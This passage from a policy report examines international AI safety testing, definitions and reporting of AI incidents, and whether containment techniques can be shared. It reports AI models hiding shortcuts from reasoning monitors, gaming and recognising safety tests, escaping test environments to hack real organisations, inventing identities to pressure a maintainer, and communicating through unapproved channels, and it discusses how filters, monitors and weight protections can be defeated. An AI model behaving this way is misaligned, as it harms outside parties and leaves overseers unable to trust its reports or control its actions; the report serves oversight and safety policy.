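If sharing builds capacity, the newer institutes should gradually take on more of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of all three joint tests to identify what each member did. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office ran tests or variations in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three.

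Kenya's case is the most informative because its role grew. In the second test, its staff reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili answers. By the third, they were also writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks that matter in Kenya into an international evaluation. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Four institutes outside the leadership contributed substantially to the third test's design, and Kenya's was the only one of them that didn't run models. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the records whether Kenya chose this arrangement. Canada's similar position suggests that national income isn't the whole explanation.

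A country in Kenya's position knows how a test works but may be unable to repeat it when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power or model access were at most partly independent. Only two projects controlled both, and neither was very expensive. One used about 20 hours of processor time for its main study, and the other used a university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteer reviewers.

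Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The leading institutes would lose some control, and the work would probably go more slowly. But the change would address a weakness in the results, since the AI judges were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little or no say in how the judging worked. For instance, the third test covered Hindi and Telugu, but no Indian institute belongs to the network.

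### The network in 2026, and China's place outside it

The network took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has ten members, and China has still not joined.

The main product this year from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a guide for outside evaluators, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July. The guide advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, score every model by the same criteria, record each change to the instructions and check automatic grading against human judgement. The pilot had shown why such details matter. But the guide covers only automated tests that others have already built. It leaves out agents, attempts to break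 safeguards and studies of human uplift, the areas where governments worry most about misuse. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will turn to agents next.

Other signs are mixed. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint test later than that of July 2025, and the United States didn't take part in that one. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI (2026) later promised to keep advocating for high scientific standards and "U.S. interests" in the network. Some members also make two-way agreements. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with Australia's institute to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings.

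In February 2025, China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-styled counterpart to the safety institutes. The association takes no part in the network's tests, but China does join in broader scientific work. Along with other countries and organisations, it has a nominee on the panel that advised Bengio (2026) on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. Joint testing is harder than reviewing shared evidence because it requires people to exchange code and logs.

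Some Chinese officials and scientists want to go further. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety, called for work towards mutual international recognition of evaluation results. Countries would then accept each other's tests, which would save companies from repeating them. But when three friendly institutes tested the same model, their scores differed by almost ten points, so rivals would need to agree on methods first.

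### What competitors gain from sharing

Chinese and Western researchers have already agreed on some of what is worth sharing. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor to the 2026 Singapore report on research priorities. Two of the eight members of its planning committee were from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Lab. They took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers or governments.

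Song and colleagues divide safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. In each, they look for "areas of mutual interest", research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest, even with competitors. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but cooperate on safety information. A finding belongs in such an area if it gives its owner little competitive advantage and helps prevent harm that everyone would suffer.

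One example is a risk threshold, the level of some dangerous ability at which a developer must act. A rival that learns the threshold can judge danger better but can't use it to build a better model. The list also includes some verification methods, risk management standards and risk evaluations. Evaluations are a less certain case because Blomquist and colleagues counted some advanced ones among the safety work that is hard to separate from capability.

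A country can benefit from sharing even when it gets nothing in return. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An accident in either country could have endangered both. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

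### A finding from Google

Google published a finding of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%.

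That number alone made the training look successful, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned, at least in part, to keep quiet about shortcuts instead of avoiding them. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other developers can use the finding because the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. The number they are most likely to watch improves while the behaviour gets harder to see. They can check whether any of their own training penalties affect the written reasoning, and look for shortcuts in what a model does as well as in what it writes. Safety institutes can use the finding when they read a model's transcripts for signs of trouble. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the developer has trained the model to keep its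 reasoning clean, so the institutes have reason to ask how the training worked.

The finding would barely help an attacker because it reveals no prompt that defeats a safeguard and no flaw in a particular product. It comes from one accident at one company, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Developers can act on the warning before anyone knows how large the effect is elsewhere, because checking where a penalty applies takes little effort.

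### What Chinese developers publish

Other countries have a practical interest in how Chinese companies test their models. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall says their growing popularity exposes the limits of safeguards that a developer controls.

Chinese companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, and nine had one by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

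The figure may miss tests that companies ran but did not publish. It also counts a minor variant as heavily as a flagship model, so a company that reported only on its most powerful system would still score badly. Some companies outside China also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from Europe.

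Outside testing is growing in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a new round of tests by CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government that began such testing in 2024 and now covers agents, coding models and smartphones. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tests leading models on a public monitoring platform. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that in early 2026 safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

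In November 2026 DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation from Concordia AI. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed on a payment in advance that didn't depend on the outcome. DeepSeek still paid for the work, and Concordia may hope for more work from it. But a foreign institute can read the assessment and compare it with its own results, which it can't do with a private test.

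### Leaks, targets and shared blind spots

The more widely a test circulates, the sooner its questions may end up in training data, which would make its scores unreliable. The organizers of the joint tests knowingly took this risk. They used public benchmarks, and Singapore published the translated questions from the second test. Evaluators usually address the problem by sharing the software, the protocol and a practice set but keeping the actual test questions private. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this contamination, and Song and colleagues want evaluators to keep tests secure and maintain them over time.

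This works as long as somebody keeps writing new questions, which is expensive. Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the questions. An institute that receives only the results of a private test can't repeat it, so the secrecy that protects the measurement makes Kenya's problem worse. Institutes could reduce this problem if each wrote private questions in its own language to a common design. Their tests would then be comparable, and no single institute would hold all the answers.

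A test can also lose its value without leaking. Developers who know what it rewards may aim for a high score instead of safety, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this test awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

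A model can often tell from the scenario itself that a test isn't real, so keeping tests secret would not solve this. In the third joint test, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation. One agent applied for a social security number with a fake identity it had created, while cautioning that such simulations call for responsible use. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this apparent awareness to unrealistic tools. Institutes that share their failures can learn which details reveal that a scenario is a test, and then build more convincing tests.

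The objection about blind spots is harder to answer. If every institute uses the same software and questions, all of them will miss the same dangers, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Thurnherr warns of this research "monoculture" and adds that a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. The second joint test shows how this could happen. A single AI judge graded the answers in all ten languages and repeatedly accepted answers that gave a warning and then harmful help. Human reviewers caught the error only because the institutes had decided in advance to check the judge's work.

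Some duplication is therefore worthwhile. In the third test, France tried a different model and different instructions for the judge, while South Korea varied the models' size and settings. The strongest evidence comes from the first test. If Britain and the United States had borrowed Singapore's code, all three might have reported about 90% in mathematics and had no reason to look for a mistake. They found it because they worked separately and then shared their code. Institutes can still catch such mistakes with little extra work by running important tests independently before exchanging code.

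## Can countries agree on what an AI incident is and report it?

An incident report records something an AI model actually did, rather than what an evaluation suggests it might do. Governments can learn from each other's incidents much as they learn from each other's tests, provided they record them in a similar way. An incident taxonomy is an agreed set of categories for recording incidents. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a country with a long list of AI incidents has unusually dangerous systems or just uses a broader definition.

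Suppose a company in California tests an AI agent by having it attack a fictional clinic on a network that is supposed to be closed, but someone has left an internet connection open. The agent finds the booking system of a real hospital in Portugal, breaks in, reads 200 patient records and stops. No patient misses an appointment, and the company discovers the break-in three weeks later.

A taxonomy must specify whether near misses count, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. Even if the agent had failed to get into the hospital, a report would have been useful because the connection would still have been open to the next agent. But a large developer runs many thousands of tests, and no regulator can read about every odd result, so the taxonomy also needs a severity threshold. The cause of an incident can also be hard to classify. In the hospital case, the agent broke in,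 but a person had left the connection open, and the hospital may have had poor security.

The rules must also specify who reports to whom. The company knows the most about the break-in but has the most to lose by reporting it, and the hospital may not know that anything happened. California can regulate the company, but the patients are in Portugal. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. They identify seven features that define a reporting system, beginning with its policy goal. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Under that system, the hospital could report the break-in even if the company did not.

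### Definitions of an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has the most developed international definition. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and certain legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD separately records near misses and other events that could plausibly lead to such harm as hazards.

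The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lists harms and near harms together. Human editors review each submission and group news reports about the same event under one number. The database has no legal force, and its editors can include an event without deciding whether anyone broke a law.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which covers nearly the same harms as the OECD definition but sets a higher bar for most of them. Harm to health must be serious or fatal, disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible, and harm to property or the environment must be serious. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights doesn't have to be serious to count. The Act's definition excludes near misses.

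California's SB 53 has a still narrower category, the "critical safety incident". It includes death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by its theft. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

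The table applies these definitions to three versions of the hospital case.

| What the agent does | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get in and fails | Hazard | Near harm, eligible for an entry | Not a serious incident | Not a critical safety incident |
| Reads 200 patient records | Incident | Harm, eligible for an entry | Probably a serious incident, because it breaches privacy rights | Not a critical safety incident |
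| Crashes the booking system, and a patient dies | Incident, probably a serious one | Harm, eligible for an entry | Serious incident | Critical safety incident, if the company had lost control of the model |

All of the definitions would probably cover the death, but only those of the OECD and the AI Incident Database would cover the failed attempt. The version with the patient records is the most contentious. European law treats data protection as a fundamental right, so the break-in probably meets the Act's definition. But the Act generally doesn't apply to testing before release, so the company might have to report the break-in only if the model was already on the market. In California, even reading every record in the hospital would not meet the threshold.

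The OECD and EU definitions are close enough for officials to convert most reports from one to the other. Agreeing on a common threshold is harder because the threshold determines how much work companies and regulators must do.

### The same event, counted four times

Perset and colleagues also wrote a reporting form for countries to adopt. They gathered 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29, seven of them compulsory. A report must include a title, a description, supporting material and the identity of the submitter. It must also state how severe the event was, what type of harm it involved and how the AI system was related to it. The choices for that last question include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error, and a reporter may select several. The company in the hospital case would probably choose human error, and the hospital would choose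 direct cause.

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the name of its developer are all optional. This lets people report an event when they know only some of the details, but it makes duplicates hard to find. If Portugal and California each received a report on the hospital under a different title, they might not realise that both reports described the same case.

Another optional question is about the steps to reproduce the incident. If a chatbot invented legal cases, these steps are harmless and help the developer fix the problem, but if an agent broke out of a test network, they are a data hazard in Bostrom's sense, and a country that adopts the form should leave them out of anything it publishes.

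The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to collect news articles and classify the events in them, can list the same incident more than once. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to their test. The monitor has at least four entries on the intrusion. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, and *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) is dated 25 July. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated 26 July, wrongly places the attack on 22 July. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), dated August, combines the intrusion with cases involving Meta and Anthropic.

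The first of those entries classifies the intrusion as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which stretches the term because the target was a website that hosts AI models. The software can also produce contradictory results. In the OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), it determined from one news article that a flaw in a Google product had led to harm, and from another that the flaw had been fixed before it caused any.

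Human editors avoid some of these errors. The AI Incident Database groups 12 reports on the Hugging Face case under one number, *Incident 1604*, and dates it to 11 July, when the intrusion took place. But it gives Anthropic's cases separate entries and dates at least one of them to 30 July, when Anthropic announced it. So the database counts an intrusion by many agents acting together once, and a few separate test runs several times.

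Both collections are useful for studying individual cases, but neither can show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), one of its editors, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For instance, the batch includes many cases from Kosovo because Atherton looked for local incidents that the foreign press had missed.

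### Who must report, and how fast

Developers now have legal duties to report some incidents to governments.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new state oversight office |
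| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems once those rules apply | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities in the country where the incident happened |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", which the EU's voluntary code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office |

New York's reporting duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Audits could strengthen the reporting duties, because an auditor with access to a company's records might find an incident that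 the company missed or chose not to report.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but both start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. In the hospital case, the company didn't know for three weeks, so the agent could have broken into a second hospital during that time without the company missing either deadline. A short deadline might even discourage a company from looking for incidents, unless the law also requires it to monitor its tests.

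Few of these reports will reach the public or another country. California exempts them from public-records requests. Its emergency office may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments aren't on the list. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names. The EU rules come closest to an international system, because national authorities that receive a report of a serious incident must notify the Commission. Confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can publish, however. If the hospital were in Brazil, these laws wouldn't require any government to warn Brazil.

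### The summer of 2026 as a test

Several testing accidents became known between July and September 2026, when the rules above either existed or were forthcoming. The organisations involved included three American developers, a British government institute and a Chinese company.

| Whose model or test | When it happened | When the organisation found out | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
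| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August, from AISI |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | – | – | 6 August, from Frontier Security |
| Google | May | By late July, according to its testing partner | 18 September, from *The Wall Street Journal* |

In the OpenAI case, the victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the incident. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a fuller account, shows that the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

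The August account also described earlier warning signs that the July statement had left out. In late May, one team had noticed unapproved internet access and communication between agents. On 5 July, OpenAI had opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, then fixed what it had found and restarted the tests. The company said the leaders who handled the July problem didn't know about the agents' communication or its significance. The omission may therefore reflect what the company understood at the time, but it made the July statement much more reassuring than the August account.

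*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for more disclosure three days after OpenAI's statement. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that by the end of July the victim, Hugging Face, was explaining the attack in much more depth than OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI added on 28 July that its models had also used accounts on four other services.

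Hugging Face also corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted, what the datasets were and what role third parties had played, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Early reports are often wrong, so a reporting system needs to accept a quick first version and require updates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had adopted misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A regulator that filed the first version under cybersecurity might never have shown it to its AI specialists.

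OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 past test runs two days after OpenAI's statement. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs and three models. The models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests in an environment run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did.

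Anthropic informed Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its report three days later. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. The report also included facts that made Anthropic look worse. One model had kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably a real company, and in one case harmful code had run on 15 real systems. To protect the affected organisations, Anthropic withheld their names and most of the transcripts, but it promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an outside review with METR.

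AISI detected its own incident through general security monitoring and contained it within about an hour. It published a post about the incident a week later, on 4 August according to Cyber Daily. AISI found that agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing, and released a technical report that Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and hadn't reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. Its post names the two models involved but not the project or the maintainer.

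Google was the slowest to disclose. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. According to an Irregular spokesperson in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), all relevant companies had learned of the problem by the end of July, having been told late that month. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. It said it had informed the three companies but didn't say when. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google found no damage and didn't consider the behaviour a case of misalignment. Google's interpretation is plausible because the model stopped once it had identified the companies as real, but outsiders had far less material to check it with than they had for Anthropic's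 similar claim.

An outside tester, the American start-up Frontier Security, announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had left a test environment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The model looked up answers on public websites and attacked nobody. Frontier Security blamed both the model's lack of safeguards and the default settings of Inspect, AISI's test software. AISI called the claims about Inspect inaccurate and irresponsible, and said users have to configure it for their own tests, according to 衡宇's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026). A neutral investigator could have examined the settings and settled the dispute.

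The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* mentions Gemini and Kimi K3 together as models that acted outside the intended scope of their tests. Both did, but under the OECD's definitions, Gemini's break-ins would probably count as incidents, while Kimi K3's search for answers would probably count as a hazard at most.

### Would the laws have forced these disclosures?

SB 53 probably didn't require companies to report most of these incidents. None of the accounts describes a death or physical injury, so the law's rule on loss of control wouldn't apply. The rule about models that deceive their developers might apply to OpenAI, whose agents got around its controls and communicated through channels it hadn't approved. A lawyer could argue that the agents exploited weak security without deceiving anyone. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies filed a report in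 California, because the state keeps such reports confidential.

The EU's code of practice fits these events better. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches connected with a model, even if no one is hurt. But only companies that sign the code commit to its deadlines.

None of these rules requires outside testers to report incidents. The American laws apply to developers, so they did not require AISI to report what happened in its own tests. Irregular had no duty to report either, though it was in the best position to see that the same mistakes had affected several companies. Extending the duty to evaluators would close this gap and would help most where one evaluator works for many developers.

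A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference except in Google's case. OpenAI disclosed its involvement within two days of the alert, and Anthropic and AISI each took about a week. The longest delays came before anyone noticed what the models were doing. Anthropic's first incident dated from April, and nobody looked for it until OpenAI disclosed its own. Better monitoring of tests would therefore have helped more than a 72-hour rule. OpenAI's account is also the best evidence that disclosure works, because it led Anthropic to find three intrusions that Anthropic and at least two of the victims had missed.

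### Liability, exposed weaknesses and the example of aviation

Companies have reasons not to report incidents. A report can provide evidence for a lawsuit or an official investigation, and the OECD's entries on the Hugging Face case mention an FBI role and an investigation by the state of Alabama. Attackers may also learn from a report which organisations have weak defences and which methods worked against them. If reporting is risky enough, companies may investigate less thoroughly or write less down.

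Aviation faced a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The American aviation regulator responded in 1976 by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which investigators examine separately and in public.

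The Irregular cases resemble the two flights. The same kind of fault affected Anthropic's tests in April and Google's in May, and a warning after the first might have prevented the second. But United's crew knew that they had nearly crashed, while nobody had noticed Anthropic's incident in April, and confidential reporting can only pass on what people already know.

Anonymity is also harder to arrange for AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so a report without names could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a report that an unreleased model had attacked a service that hosts AI datasets would have pointed to a short list of suspects. A confidential system for AI would have to either make its reports vaguer, and so less useful, or restrict who reads them, which would make them a tempting target for thieves.

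Aviation's protection covers mistakes by individuals who come forward, whereas the AI laws require companies to report on themselves. It also excludes crimes, and breaking into someone's computer is normally a crime, though courts may have trouble deciding whose intention counts when an AI agent does it. A government that copied aviation's exceptions exactly could therefore deny protection to reports of the break-ins it most wanted to hear about.

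A workable compromise would treat near misses and harmful events differently. Regulators would not penalize a company for a near miss it promptly reported to a neutral body, and that body would warn other developers without naming the company. Events that harmed outsiders would get a public account, and victims could still sue. This summer's events suggest that companies can accept the rule for harmful events. Anthropic published its report even though OpenAI was already facing intense criticism, and it withheld names and most transcripts, which showed that a public account can leave out details that help attackers. Software security has its own customs for the separate question of when to publish technical flaws.

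The compromise would also help employees. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face case includes a *New York Times* article about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about security months earlier and were ignored. In aviation, they could have reported their concerns to NASA. SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers from retaliation, but using it means accusing an employer, which is a much bigger step than filing a routine safety report.

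Aviation also has an international rule that AI lacks. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens investigates it and notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, which may take part. A similar rule would let Portugal lead the investigation of the hospital break-in, with the company and regulators in California contributing. Governments are far from agreeing on such a rule, and the notifications that Washington proposed to Beijing in September would cover only incidents related to national security. A smaller step would be to require every report to name the AI system and give the date and place of the incident, so that two countries can tell when they are looking at the same one.

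## Can containment techniques be shared without weakening them?

After the testing accidents of summer 2026, two of the organisations involved published accounts of how they had rebuilt their test environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run and changes to the tests themselves. AISI says it hopes the account will help others who do similar work. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment with several layers of isolation. Other laboratories can copy these designs, but people who want to defeat them can read them too. The models under test can also learn about them from training data, which often includes published text.

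Containment covers isolated test environments, limits on who has access, protection of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), filters that block misuse, and monitoring. Whether a country can safely share a technique depends on how much less effective it becomes once adversaries know about it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. One was that the system itself must not need to be secret, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system being used." Only the key, such as a password or a long random number, has to stay secret.

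Many people know a design, and changing it takes a long time, while a key can be replaced in minutes. Suppose a hundred laboratories encrypt their files with the same method but different keys. A thief who steals one key can read only that laboratory's files, and only until the laboratory changes its key. If the method itself were the secret, one leak would expose all hundred.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main defence because it creates false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding flaws. New encryption methods go through public competitions in which experts try to break them before anyone relies on them. But Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that openness helps only if people study the code and developers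 fix it promptly. A small institute that publishes a containment system it built itself risks helping attackers, and gains no security in return if nobody examines the system.

Applied to AI, the principle separates what a laboratory can publish from what it has to keep.

| Measure | What others can copy | What has to stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | The layout and the order of its layers | Passwords, flaws awaiting repair |
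| Access limits | The rules for approving access | Credentials, and who holds them |
| Protection of weights | Encryption methods, caps on outgoing data | Keys, alarm settings, site plans |
| Misuse filters | The general architecture, the subjects covered | The trained filter, its examples and thresholds |
| Monitoring | The kinds of monitoring, the plan for responding | The exact signals that raise an alarm |

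### Isolation, access limits and weights

Isolation fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, provided the isolation is real, because a computer with no internet connection stays disconnected even if outsiders know its design. Anthropic's breaches came through a connection it thought was closed, and AISI's came through one it had opened on purpose. Keeping the designs secret would not have prevented these breaches, but an outside reviewer might have questioned both connections. OpenAI has since used its strongest models to attack its own containment boundaries, which is better than assuming that a model won't work out where they are.

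Access limits also still work after they are published, but they depend on particular people whom an attacker could target. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights. A spy who learns of the rule learns mainly that corrupting one employee won't be enough. But a company can't replace an employee as easily as it can change a password, so it has good reason not to publish the names of the people who hold this authority. It has the same reason not to name certain customers. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output its filters don't restrict, and that arrangement is only as secure as the vetting and the accounts of those users.

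The weights matter most because the other safeguards are of little use once someone has stolen the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could strip a model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. Filters that run on the developer's servers wouldn't apply to the stolen copy.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, using methods that are already public. Weights are harder to protect while the model runs, because the chips have to decrypt them to calculate with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for chips that decrypt data only inside themselves and that can refuse access even to the computer that hosts them. Current commercial chips don't fully meet that requirement, so for now laboratories also depend on guarded buildings and trusted staff.

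Another defence relies on the large size of model weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A thief inside the network could copy out 2 terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, giving security staff far longer to notice. Knowing the limit would let a thief work out how long the theft will take, but wouldn't make it any faster. Anthropic describes its controls as preliminary. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, even for someone who had already compromised much of its network.

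A company can publish such a limit and keep the settings of the accompanying alarms private. If the alarms detect unusual traffic, the company's definition of "unusual" is useful to an intruder.

### Filters and monitors

Misuse filters fit the principle less well. Anthropic has published the outline of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another developer can build something similar from that description.

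A trained filter is a weaker secret than a cryptographic key, even if one could argue that it plays the same role and that everything else is the design. A good key is random, so a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one, whereas a filter has to respond to meaning, and each request it allows or refuses reveals a little about the boundary between the two. A company also can't replace a filter in minutes, as it could a key, and a new filter trained in the same way may share the old one's mistakes.

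Hall and colleagues see a similar difference between AI and ordinary computer security. Developers tune many AI systems, including their guardrails, to score well on some measure, and people who know the measure can aim for it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where revealing how a system works doesn't in itself make it less useful. But outsiders need to see these measures to properly judge a system for bias or other faults, so Hall and colleagues don't conclude that developers should hide them. Giving the full details to a few trusted reviewers is probably the best available answer to this conflict.

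Anthropic expects people to discover new jailbreaks that get past its filter. It looks for them with slower, more powerful classifiers, pays outsiders who report them, and retrains the filter on synthetic versions of what it finds. Other developers can copy this process safely because it depends more on speed than on secrecy. Anthropic says some have already built comparable filters for biological weapons, though its publications may not be the reason.

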